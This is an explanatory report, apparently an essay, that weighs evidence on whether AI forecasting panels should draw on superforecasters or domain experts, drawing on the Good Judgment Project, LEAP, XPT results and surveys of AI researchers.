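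The researchers compared everyone who received an invitation with those who didn't, whether or not they accepted it. This kept the enthusiasm of the people who said yes from skewing the result. An invitation improved accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035, 95% confidence interval about 0.20 to 0.33). This is strong evidence that the elite teams made their members more accurate and didn't just bring talented people together.

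It's less clear which part of the invitation helped. Invited forecasters got better teammates, a flattering title, and training. Some people below the cutoff worked alone rather than on ordinary teams, so part of the effect could come from having teammates at all. The estimate is for people near the cutoff, and the very best forecasters may have gained more or less than that.

### What the better teams did differently

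Horowitz and colleagues also analyzed the comments forecasters wrote to explain their predictions, using data on 982 people from the second and third years. Members of elite teams wrote longer first explanations and returned to questions more often. They also shared the commenting more evenly. In an elite team, the most active member typically posted three to six times as many comments on a question as the average member. In other teams, the ratio was eight or more on about half the questions.

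Teams in which more members commented were more accurate, even after controlling for training and elite status. The benefit leveled off once about 40% of the team was taking part.

The researchers then used a statistical model to sort the words in the comments into 45 topics. One topic was about teamwork, such as thanking a teammate for research or following someone's lead. Others reflected analysis, such as sharing sources or reasoning about probabilities. Explanations that combined teamwork with analysis were associated with more accurate forecasts in elite teams, but not in other teams. The researchers report two such combinations, one statistically significant at the 5% level and the other only at the 10% level.

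This doesn't prove that lively discussion causes accuracy, since keen and capable people probably also write more. But it suggests a risk for mixed teams. If generalists defer to the one machine learning researcher in the group, their discussion will look like those of the less accurate teams.

### No experiment varied the share of experts

The Good Judgment Project varied forecasters' training, how they worked together and whether they joined an elite team. Horowitz and colleagues also mention a fourth-year experiment on how to hold forecasters accountable. None of these experiments varied the proportion of subject experts, and the researchers note that their participants were not experts in international politics.

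According to Medical Xpress, the volunteers included computer scientists, financial investors and mathematicians. A team with an investor may have had an advantage on the question about Greek debt, but the experiments weren't designed to measure that.

This research supports selecting good forecasters and letting them work in teams, but it isn't evidence for or against mixing them with experts. The elite teams did very well with only generalists, and we don't know whether adding a specialist to each would have improved them further.

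### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

A popular argument for generalists is that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could see classified information. If true, this would be strong evidence against paying for expertise. The claim became widely known through a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who cited a participant in the project and reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for these analysts.

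People usually cite a different source for it, an unpublished 2015 paper by IARPA program manager Seth Goldstein and his colleagues. Ignatius can't have relied on the paper's full results. Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and Marc Koehler of Good Judgment Inc. point out that fewer than 20% of its 139 questions had closed when the column appeared. They suggest he may have seen data from the previous year, but they don't know.

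Goldstein and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market in which analysts traded on the outcomes of events. The questions ran from fall 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method had a Brier score of 0.15, which was 34.7% lower (before rounding) than the analysts' market score of 0.23.

That method was "All Surveys Logit", a formula for combining forecasts from the project's surveys. It selected some participants and weighted their forecasts based on their past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results. It then moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1.

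The surveys included thousands of regular forecasters but only a few dozen superforecasters. In their 2022 review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin originally described the result as a win for superforecasters. They corrected the description after a commenter, Tim Oliver, objected, and Good Judgment Inc. later confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool.

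Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer an indirect comparison instead. The following year, the project ran a prediction market for superforecasters, whose accuracy wasn't significantly different from that of All Surveys Logit on the same questions. If that also held a year earlier, a superforecaster market would have beaten the analysts' market by a similar margin. This is a reasonable guess, but it combines results from two years with different questions, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two methods were equally accurate.

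The way Goldstein and colleagues combined the project's forecasts also made a large difference. The table shows how three methods compared with the analysts' market, according to Leech and Yagudin.

| Good Judgment Project method | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Simple average | Notably worse |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| All Surveys Logit | 34.7% better |

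Comparing one market with another is fairer because both sides use a similar method. Leech and Yagudin's later article gives the amateurs a 10% advantage, apparently in this comparison, but the difference was not statistically significant. Goldstein and colleagues also chose All Surveys Logit from about twenty methods after the results were in, which tends to make the chosen method look better than it is, although they reported that several others came within 2% of it.

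Yagudin expects that a similar formula would have made the analysts' forecasts much more accurate too. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, so it's unclear how much of the gap would remain. Oliver suggested other possible explanations, including that the project's forecasters were paid and that analysts tend to trust information too much because it is secret.

It's also doubtful that the analysts were domain experts on these questions. Christian Ruhl, another commenter on the review, noted that analysts tend to specialize but could forecast on anything in the market, so a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble. This would make experts look worse than they are. However, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) points out that the market's users were a small,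 self-selected subset of analysts, and may have been better than average at forecasting.

Most analysts write reports rather than trade in markets, and vague wording makes these reports hard to score. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) dealt with this by having readers assign probabilities to the statements in 41 reports. Leech and Yagudin note that the average Brier score ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on the reader, so the readers' own forecasting ability may have influenced the results as much as the analysts' did.

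Analysts with secret information sometimes do better. Leech and Yagudin recall that US intelligence was warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from early December 2021, while Metaculus users didn't consider one more likely than not until mid-February. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) think US intelligence agencies make too little use of crowd forecasts, but they still see these forecasts as a complement to traditional analysis rather than a substitute.

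### How strong is the evidence against domain experts?

Leech and Yagudin's 2022 review covers all the studies they could find that compare experts with skilled forecasters. They were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. But they found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with domain experts, and thought the analysis was weak. Some studies used experts who had goals besides accuracy, and others had too few experts to produce a good combined forecast. In the best study they found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

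Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and it found an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters. The study appears to be a project by the forecasting company Hypermind that covered 217 questions about infectious disease. The most accurate participants in that project were experts with forecasting experience. Leech and Yagudin caution that all the experts had volunteered to forecast, so a typical expert might have done worse. Even so, a 3% advantage is small enough that an organizer with easy access to experts would have little reason to avoid them.

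Another common source for the claim is Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which reported on forecasts he had collected since the 1980s. Experts often failed to beat simple statistical models, and the people Tetlock called "dilettantes" did about as well as specialists. Leech went back to the book after publishing the review and found that the dilettantes were experts with doctorates, forecasting outside their areas. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. The book therefore shows that narrow specialization added little for highly educated people, but it can't show that experts lose to skilled amateurs, because Tetlock hadn't yet identified any such amateurs.

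The review drew several replies. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc. objected that most of the research it covers doesn't include superforecasters. He's right, but that also makes it hard to claim that superforecasters are better than experts. Hatch also said that the best results come from using superforecasters and experts together, so even the company that sells superforecasts doesn't argue for leaving experts out. Ruhl thought forecasting platforms were promising mainly because they could identify good experts more reliably than a doctorate does.

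By 2023, Leech and Yagudin had come to think that top forecasters have a small advantage over experts on average in the fields that researchers have studied. They suspected that the advantage is 10% or more over experts with no training in probability. They found too little research to say whether top forecasters beat top experts.

### From short-run geopolitics to AI

The questions in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for about three and a half months on average, and none stayed open for much longer than a year. Kokotajlo adds that IARPA chose questions whose reasonable answers would fall between 10% and 90%. Many important questions about AI concern events years or decades away, and some of those events may have probabilities well below 10%.

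Skill held up over somewhat longer periods. According to Tetlock's book, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But Kokotajlo reports that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years out and much harder to predict after five or ten. If good forecasters lose most of their advantage over that time, their skill won't help much with long-run questions about AI.

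Good forecasters also relied on reference classes. When participants in the project recorded which parts of their training they had used, only the use of reference classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. Reference classes are less useful for unprecedented AI events. Kokotajlo thinks the project's methods look like general ways of finding the truth rather than tricks for predicting geopolitics, and would use them for AI despite these limits.

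Technical difficulty is a separate problem. Leech and Yagudin suggest that people need some understanding of machine learning to predict how its capabilities will develop, and that it might be better to look for competent practitioners who are excited about forecasting. They gave this only 40% confidence. In their later article, they say that in a field like research mathematics, people without deep expertise will most likely not even understand the question. But many questions about AI require little mathematics, such as whether a legislature will pass an AI bill or how much a company will spend on data centers.

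An organizer could also test generalists on AI directly. Since 25 geopolitical questions were enough to separate strong forecasters from weak ones, a year of short-run AI questions might do the same. The test would probably need more than 25 questions, because many AI questions depend on the overall pace of progress. Someone who expects fast progress could score well on all of those in a year when progress is fast, without being more skilled than other forecasters.

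## The case for relying on specialists, and which specialists

People who prefer specialists argue that two habits of good geopolitical forecasters, starting from a reference class and following the news, work less well for AI.

Choosing the right reference class can take technical knowledge. Someone forecasting AI scores on a new mathematics test might look at earlier tests, where scores rose quickly and then leveled off. That comparison could mislead if companies have just begun training models in a new way. Some abilities also appear abruptly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Past scores would have been little help in predicting that improvement. But according to the same report, researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, so specialists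 may not predict them either.

News also helps less when it leaves out the important facts. A downgrade of Greek debt makes headlines within hours, while an AI company may never announce that a large training run went badly. Leading companies have also been publishing less at the main academic venues, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about a survey of AI researchers. This is an argument for relying on company employees in particular, since a professor of machine learning largely has to use the same public papers as a diligent generalist.

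Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, give the example of FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The best AI score on its main tiers rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025. A generalist who checked on the field once a year would have started from a badly outdated score, whereas many specialists keep up as part of their job.

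Many important questions about AI depend on more than machine learning. The share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars depends on how well the software drives, but also on permits, prices and whether passengers trust the cars. A machine learning researcher may know no more about those things than any other well-informed person. An organizer who wants specialists therefore has to decide which fields to recruit from.

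### Matching disciplines to questions

The table sorts AI questions by the knowledge they seem to need. The evidence is limited, and most of it concerns what people know and how their forecasts differ rather than whose forecasts came true.

| Question | Who plausibly has an advantage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Machine learning researchers, especially at AI companies | They hear about new methods early, but their forecasts resemble those of other experts |
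| Training spending | Company staff and financial analysts | They know budgets and supply limits; no direct test |
| Adoption | Economists and people in the industry concerned | Economists and AI experts forecast similar levels of use |
| Productivity | Economists | Their forecasts differ clearly from those of AI experts only if AI progress is rapid |
| Regulation | Policy specialists and skilled generalists | Generalists did well on similar political questions |
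| Catastrophe | No single discipline | No relevant track record |

Inside knowledge can mislead someone who doesn't read the question carefully. One LEAP question asked about global private investment in AI, as reported by Our World in Data. The total for 2024 was $130 billion, but this series leaves out much of what large companies spend, including the cost of data centers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that just five technology companies had $448 billion in capital spending in 2025. An insider thinking of those budgets could have given an answer several times too high.

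Questions about regulation are the most similar to those the Good Judgment Project's forecasters were good at. Karger and colleagues asked how likely the United States was to adopt each of six policies by the end of 2026. Economists' median answers ranged from less than 1% for a universal basic income or a job guarantee to 15% for a large federal program to speed up AI research. Knowing how Congress works is probably more useful for such questions than knowing machine learning or economics.

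Catastrophe is the hardest case because it could involve AI behavior, biology, weapons and government responses. Technical knowledge helps people describe how a catastrophe might happen, but it doesn't show that they can put a sensible probability on one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that experts necessarily lack a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), so it is hard to tell whether their probabilities are well calibrated. The same is true of predicting an AI catastrophe.

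### A panel with four disciplines

LEAP is an example of a multidisciplinary panel. FRI recruited computer scientists from lists of highly cited authors and top-rated conference papers. It found economists through their publications, conferences on AI and an existing panel of prominent economists. Industry experts had contributed to leading models or worked at well-funded AI companies, and policy experts worked at institutions prominent in debates about AI. FRI also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others.

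In the first three surveys, 339 experts gave at least one complete set of forecasts.

| Group | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, and 10 are among the 200 most cited authors in AI |
| Industry professionals | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy experts | 119 | Most work at think tanks and research centers such as Brookings and RAND |

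Not everyone answers every survey, and the second had responses from 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists, 97 think-tank researchers and 58 superforecasters. FRI pays experts about $167 per survey and superforecasters half as much, with extra prizes for accuracy. But the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert. If spending more time improves accuracy, superforecasters have an advantage unrelated to skill or knowledge.

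The four disciplines gave similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of disciplines on every forecast where a higher or lower number clearly meant faster AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. They regard this as similar to what chance would produce, and find no sign that economists are systematically skeptical or AI company employees systematically optimistic. Chance would produce about 20 on average, but the comparisons overlap because the same people forecast the same quantities for several dates, so it's hard to say whether 32 is too many to be due to chance.

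The groups were also small. By a rough calculation, a test of this kind with 70 people in each group would detect a difference of half a standard deviation about 80% of the time, but a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation only about 30% of the time. For example, the middle half of all experts expected AI to assist with between 9% and 30% of US work hours in 2030, and with a spread that wide, the test could easily miss a gap of a few percentage points between economists and industry professionals.

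Even so, discipline probably explains little of the disagreement. A difference of half a standard deviation between two equally large groups would account for only about 6% of the variance in their members' forecasts. Murphy and colleagues don't report how much of the variation lies within disciplines. They attribute 51% of the total variation to disagreement between individuals and 49% to each individual's own uncertainty, which people sometimes misread as a split between and within disciplines.

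One question in the second survey was whether AI would by 2040 solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave this a probability above 81%, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. The optimists most often cited a public statement by the head of Google DeepMind in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Most of the pessimists didn't mention the statement, and a few dismissed it. So part of the disagreement may have come from whether experts had noticed and trusted the statement, rather than from their training.

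These results weaken the case for spreading a panel across disciplines. If computer scientists and economists give nearly the same median across many questions, their medians will miss by nearly the same amount, and a panel with both will be barely more accurate than a panel of the same size with only one. Recruiting from several disciplines may still improve the explanations experts write or the questions an organizer asks.

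Superforecasters differed from the experts more often. They predicted less progress in 26% of comparisons and more in 4%, with no significant difference in the other 69%. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Superforecasters were more optimistic about drugs, expecting AI-discovered ones to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. Some of the contrast with the disciplines is statistical, because comparing superforecasters with the whole expert panel makes small differences easier to detect.

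### Economists and AI experts on the economy

Karger and colleagues compared economists with AI experts on questions where economists should have an advantage. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 in industry and 25 in policy), 38 superforecasters, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, far longer than a LEAP survey.

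Participants gave overall forecasts and forecasts that assumed a particular pace of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. An economist can forecast growth in that scenario without judging how likely the scenario is. The table shows median forecasts.

| Forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual US growth around 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
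| Annual US growth around 2050 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Growth around 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Labor force participation in 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

Which group the organizer asks makes no difference for 2030. The groups differ widely over growth in the rapid scenario, with forecasts of 3.5% and 5.3% a year. An economy doubles in about 20 years at the lower rate and about 13 at the higher. AI experts also expected 8% unemployment in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with the economists' 6%.

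Economists explained their caution mainly by pointing to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. Both kinds of specialist can help assess this reference-class argument. Economists know how slowly firms adopted those technologies, while AI experts may be better placed to judge whether the comparison holds for machines that could do much of the work of installing and adapting themselves.

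Economists disagreed with one another more than their median differed from the AI experts' median. For growth around 2030 under rapid progress, the two medians were 3.3% and 3.7%, while the middle half of the economists' forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

Karger and colleagues also asked whether economists disagree because they expect different AI progress or because they expect different effects from the same progress. They used each economist's probability of rapid progress, together with the economist's range of growth forecasts with and without it. They then divided the total variance in two steps. One step separates variance within a scenario from variance between the average outcomes of different scenarios. The other separates each person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people. For growth around 2030, the shares were:

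| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| About growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| About which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about economic effects was therefore about 50 times as important as disagreement about AI progress. If this is right, better forecasts of AI capabilities would settle very little of the argument about growth, which is a good reason to include economists on a panel that forecasts growth. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree about the AI rather than the economics.

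However, the result depends on the scenarios. Participants may have pictured different abilities when they read the same description, in which case some of the apparent disagreement about economics is about AI. The calculation also combined the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides any disagreement about which of those is more likely. The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of only 14%, which limits how much it can contribute to the total.

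None of this shows that economists are more accurate. No one can score the 2050 forecasts yet, and those for the rapid scenario can be scored only if rapid progress happens. Karger and colleagues also suggest that participants may have stuck too closely to the past values that the survey displayed prominently.

### What surveys of AI researchers show

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine learning researchers about the future of AI since 2016. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The latest survey went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

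The surveys included two questions about full automation: when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when it would be possible to automate every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The table shows the years in which the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
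|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has shrunk but is still large. A ministry using the latest survey would expect full automation in 16 years if it asked only about tasks, and in 72 years if it asked only about occupations. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording contribute to it. Whatever the explanation, the experts can't simply have been reporting a date they had already settled on.

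Their answers also changed quickly. The date for every task moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and wording can't explain this, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the earlier surveys. ChatGPT came out in between, so a large revision may have been reasonable, but the 2022 answers were still a poor guide to what the same field would believe a year later. The latest answers were 21 months old when they appeared.

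More careful surveys have similar problems. The median LEAP expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, but the median economist in the study by Karger and colleagues expected 10.1%. LEAP's economists didn't differ systematically from its other experts, so some of this gap probably comes from how and when FRI asked. LEAP also asked what share of its panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which FRI first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It later changed the wording, because a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should give rapid progress almost no chance of winning the vote.

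In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts also arrived at 10%, but for more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody introduces further safeguards. That is a far milder event over a much shorter period, so the matching figures don't mean the two groups agree.

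Researchers don't agree on what AI can already do. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 people who had published on AI or contributed to papers. About 22% said that AGI already exists, and 52% said that achieving it will take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the field, but a forecast of when AGI will arrive is hard to interpret if some respondents think it's already here.

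### Who counts as an AI expert

Publishing in a field, working at a leading laboratory and understanding AI risk are different qualifications, and a panel recruited for one may lack the others. AI Impacts recruited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received replies from about 10%, and analyzed the answers of 1,580 respondents. The researchers think this probably left employees of the leading AI companies underrepresented. Those employees have the strongest claim to know something that generalists can't look up.

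For LEAP, FRI tried harder to reach employees of top AI laboratories but had trouble getting them to respond. They made up about 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents, twice their share of the invitations. FRI gave underrepresented groups more weight, and the main results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for differences between the laboratory employees who answered and those who were too busy or not allowed to answer.

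The economics study had similar difficulties. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary of the paper for a general audience, refers to "69 leading economists". Most had been cited at least 1,000 times, but 63% had never published in a top-five economics journal. FRI had tried to recruit a group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two of them took part.

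People can also belong to more than one category. FRI sorted LEAP's members by their current employer, so a highly cited academic who had moved to an AI company counted as an industry professional. This may be one reason computer scientists and industry professionals gave such similar forecasts.

Choosing people who understand AI risk creates another kind of bias, because many of them entered the field out of worry. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of its 22 interviews by autumn 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found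 participants through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something to say, and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are a good source of detailed arguments from insiders, but their probabilities can't be treated as representative of laboratory employees in general.

The heads of the leading AI companies probably have the best access to unpublished results. They predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but most LEAP experts rejected such early dates. Company leaders may have known something the panel didn't, but they also had products to sell and investors to persuade. Employees can face a similar conflict of interest. In her interview with Palisade, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her claims because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

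## Who has forecast AI progress more accurately so far

On AI questions with known outcomes, domain experts have mostly been more accurate than superforecasters, and both groups have usually expected too little progress. But there are few such questions, and several measure nearly the same thing. Some prominent specialists, including heads of AI companies, have greatly overestimated progress.

### The resolved XPT questions

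The XPT offers the cleanest comparison because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions over the same months. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 resolved questions in September 2025, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

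These scores cover all 38 questions, but the experts did better on the four AI outcomes that FRI singled out. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Question | What it tests | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics with free-form answers | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Comprehension of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
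| Olympiad gold | Written proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but always less than 50%. Both groups rated the Olympiad result the least likely. Willison reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's and OpenAI's systems each scored 35 out of 42 in July 2025, solving the first five problems but not the sixth.

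### What a mixed pool would have scored

The log penalty is a useful alternative to the Brier score when probabilities are small. It is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, with the sign reversed. A forecaster who was certain and right gets 0, and one who said 50% gets 0.69. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so it punishes someone who said 2% much more than someone who said 8%. On the Olympiad question, the penalties are:

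- Experts: −ln(0.086) ≈ 2.45
- Superforecasters: −ln(0.023) ≈ 3.77
- A mixed pool that averages the two, at 5.45%: −ln(0.0545) ≈ 2.91

As with the Brier score, the pool does better than the average of the two groups, which is 3.11 here, but worse than the experts alone. The order is the same on the other three AI questions. Across all four, the average penalty is 1.55 for the experts, 1.94 for the pool and 2.60 for the superforecasters.

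The average of two forecasts can be more accurate than both only if the true value lies between them. If one group had expected an AI model to score 60% on a test and the other 80%, their average of 70% would have been closest to a result of 71%. On these four questions, both groups' forecasts were too low, so the average could only be the second most accurate. Someone choosing a forecast in 2022 didn't know that both groups would be too low, and the average would have been better than the worse group's forecast and only moderately less accurate than the better group's.

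### Four outcomes from one trend

The experts' lead on all four questions is less impressive than it sounds. Their probabilities were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, the evidence would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, the product of these ratios.

But the outcomes had a common cause. General-purpose AI models improved faster than most people expected after 2022. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that scores on five more recent benchmarks are also quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability.

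A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much correlation between the outcomes weakens the evidence. If n observations have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nobody knows ρ for the XPT questions. If it were 0.8, the four outcomes would count as about 1.2 observations, and at 0.5 they would count as 1.6. The evidence for the experts, which is 65 to 1 if the outcomes are independent, would then fall to somewhere between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1. An organizer who already had good reasons to trust superforecasters could reasonably keep trusting them.

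### Experts were further off on climate technology

Experts are not always more accurate than superforecasters about their own fields. On two of the XPT's climate questions, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

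Specialists may tend to expect faster progress in their own field than superforecasters do, which could explain the results on both AI and climate. They would then look accurate when a technology advances quickly and inaccurate when it stalls, without being better judges in either case. The climate medians may be noisy, since the XPT had only nine climate experts, but the direction matches what happened on AI.

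Alternatively, AI experts may have had useful knowledge that the superforecasters lacked. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would need AI questions on which progress was disappointing. Experts would have missed badly on those questions if they were merely optimistic, but should have been doubtful in advance if they had real insight.

### No-change and trend forecasts

FRI compared participants' forecasts with two simple formulas, a trend line and a prediction that nothing would change. Individual participants failed to beat either one. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still didn't beat the trend line.

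The choice of questions helps explain this result. According to FRI, many were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast does very well on these. It must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose even more than the participants expected.

A trend forecast also depends on which trend the forecaster continues. In the XPT, forecasters predicted how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. The median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts, according to Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI. The research group Epoch estimated that the largest reasonable training run in 2023 already cost about $60 million, so the superforecasters' median was almost certainly too low and the experts' median probably was too.

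The participants' written reasons show how this happened. One team noted that on an older trend, the largest experiment in 2021 would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Extending that trend to 2023 or 2024 would have given $200 billion, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies. Some participants concluded that costs had flattened at around $10 million. Others pointed to budget cuts at Meta and Google, or to a shortage of training text. Forecasts based on the old trend would have been far too high and forecasts of flat costs too low, so the participants had to decide which period to base their forecasts on.

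AI researchers may be better placed to make that decision, but this question is weak evidence that they are. Too few AI experts answered it, so Hadshar's "experts" include specialists in other subjects, who made up about a third of those answering.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. There could still be a modest difference in either direction. But if a model's forecasts are about as good and cost almost nothing, a human panel of any composition has to improve on them to be worth its price.

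### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

An earlier test began in 2021, when the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from the forecasting company Hypermind. One of the benchmarks was MATH, which his group had helped create. When the group released it in January 2021, the best model answered only about 7% of its problems correctly. Scores rose so slowly with model size that MATH's creators thought larger models alone would not be enough to do well on it. At least one person told the group the benchmark was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do.

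Hypermind's forecasters expected scores to reach 52% a few years later, which Steinhardt found surprisingly bold. By mid-2022, a Google model had already scored 50.3%. Steinhardt (2022) wrote in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress had been much faster than the forecasters predicted. A forecaster who had continued the early trend in model size would presumably have done even worse.

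Hypermind's software may have made the forecasts look more overconfident than they were. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, one participant said that the interface limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. The participant still thought there was a 90% chance that the 50.3% result would have been above a freely chosen 90% interval. The limit may have mattered more for MMLU.

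The errors could also be due to weak forecasters. Steinhardt later said these particular forecasters seemed not to be very good at AI questions, or hadn't tried hard enough. But he had also consulted forecasters who focused on AI and registered their predictions in advance, and they were surprised too.

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU in July 2022. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, he compared them with forecasts from Hypermind, Metaculus and the XPT. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, and Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress the most.

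A specialist therefore did better than one group of generalists and about as well as an open crowd. This is weak evidence, because Steinhardt is one person and forecast after the 50.3% result had surprised him. The review also says that AI experts systematically underestimated progress in this experiment, but Steinhardt's evidence about experts in the first round was anecdotal. He and others he talked to had expected less progress.

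Larger sets of scored AI questions exist, but they don't necessarily compare experts with generalists. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress in 2019 and had Metaculus and Hypermind run them in parallel. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, far more than the AI questions resolved in the XPT. Open Philanthropy analyzed how accuracy varied with topic, crowd size and the time until the answer was known, but it covered only the Metaculus forecasts and didn't sort forecasters by expertise.

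### Biological risk from language models

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study of the risk that language models will help people cause biological harm. According to Epoch AI, the study found that superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated "uplift", the extra ability that models give someone trying to make a weapon, so the two groups again erred in the same direction.

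The biology experts knew about the threat, but they weren't necessarily specialists in language models. Forecasting uplift requires knowing which laboratory steps beginners fail at and how quickly models are improving at helping with them. A panel might therefore do better with AI researchers alongside the biologists, whether or not it also includes superforecasters.

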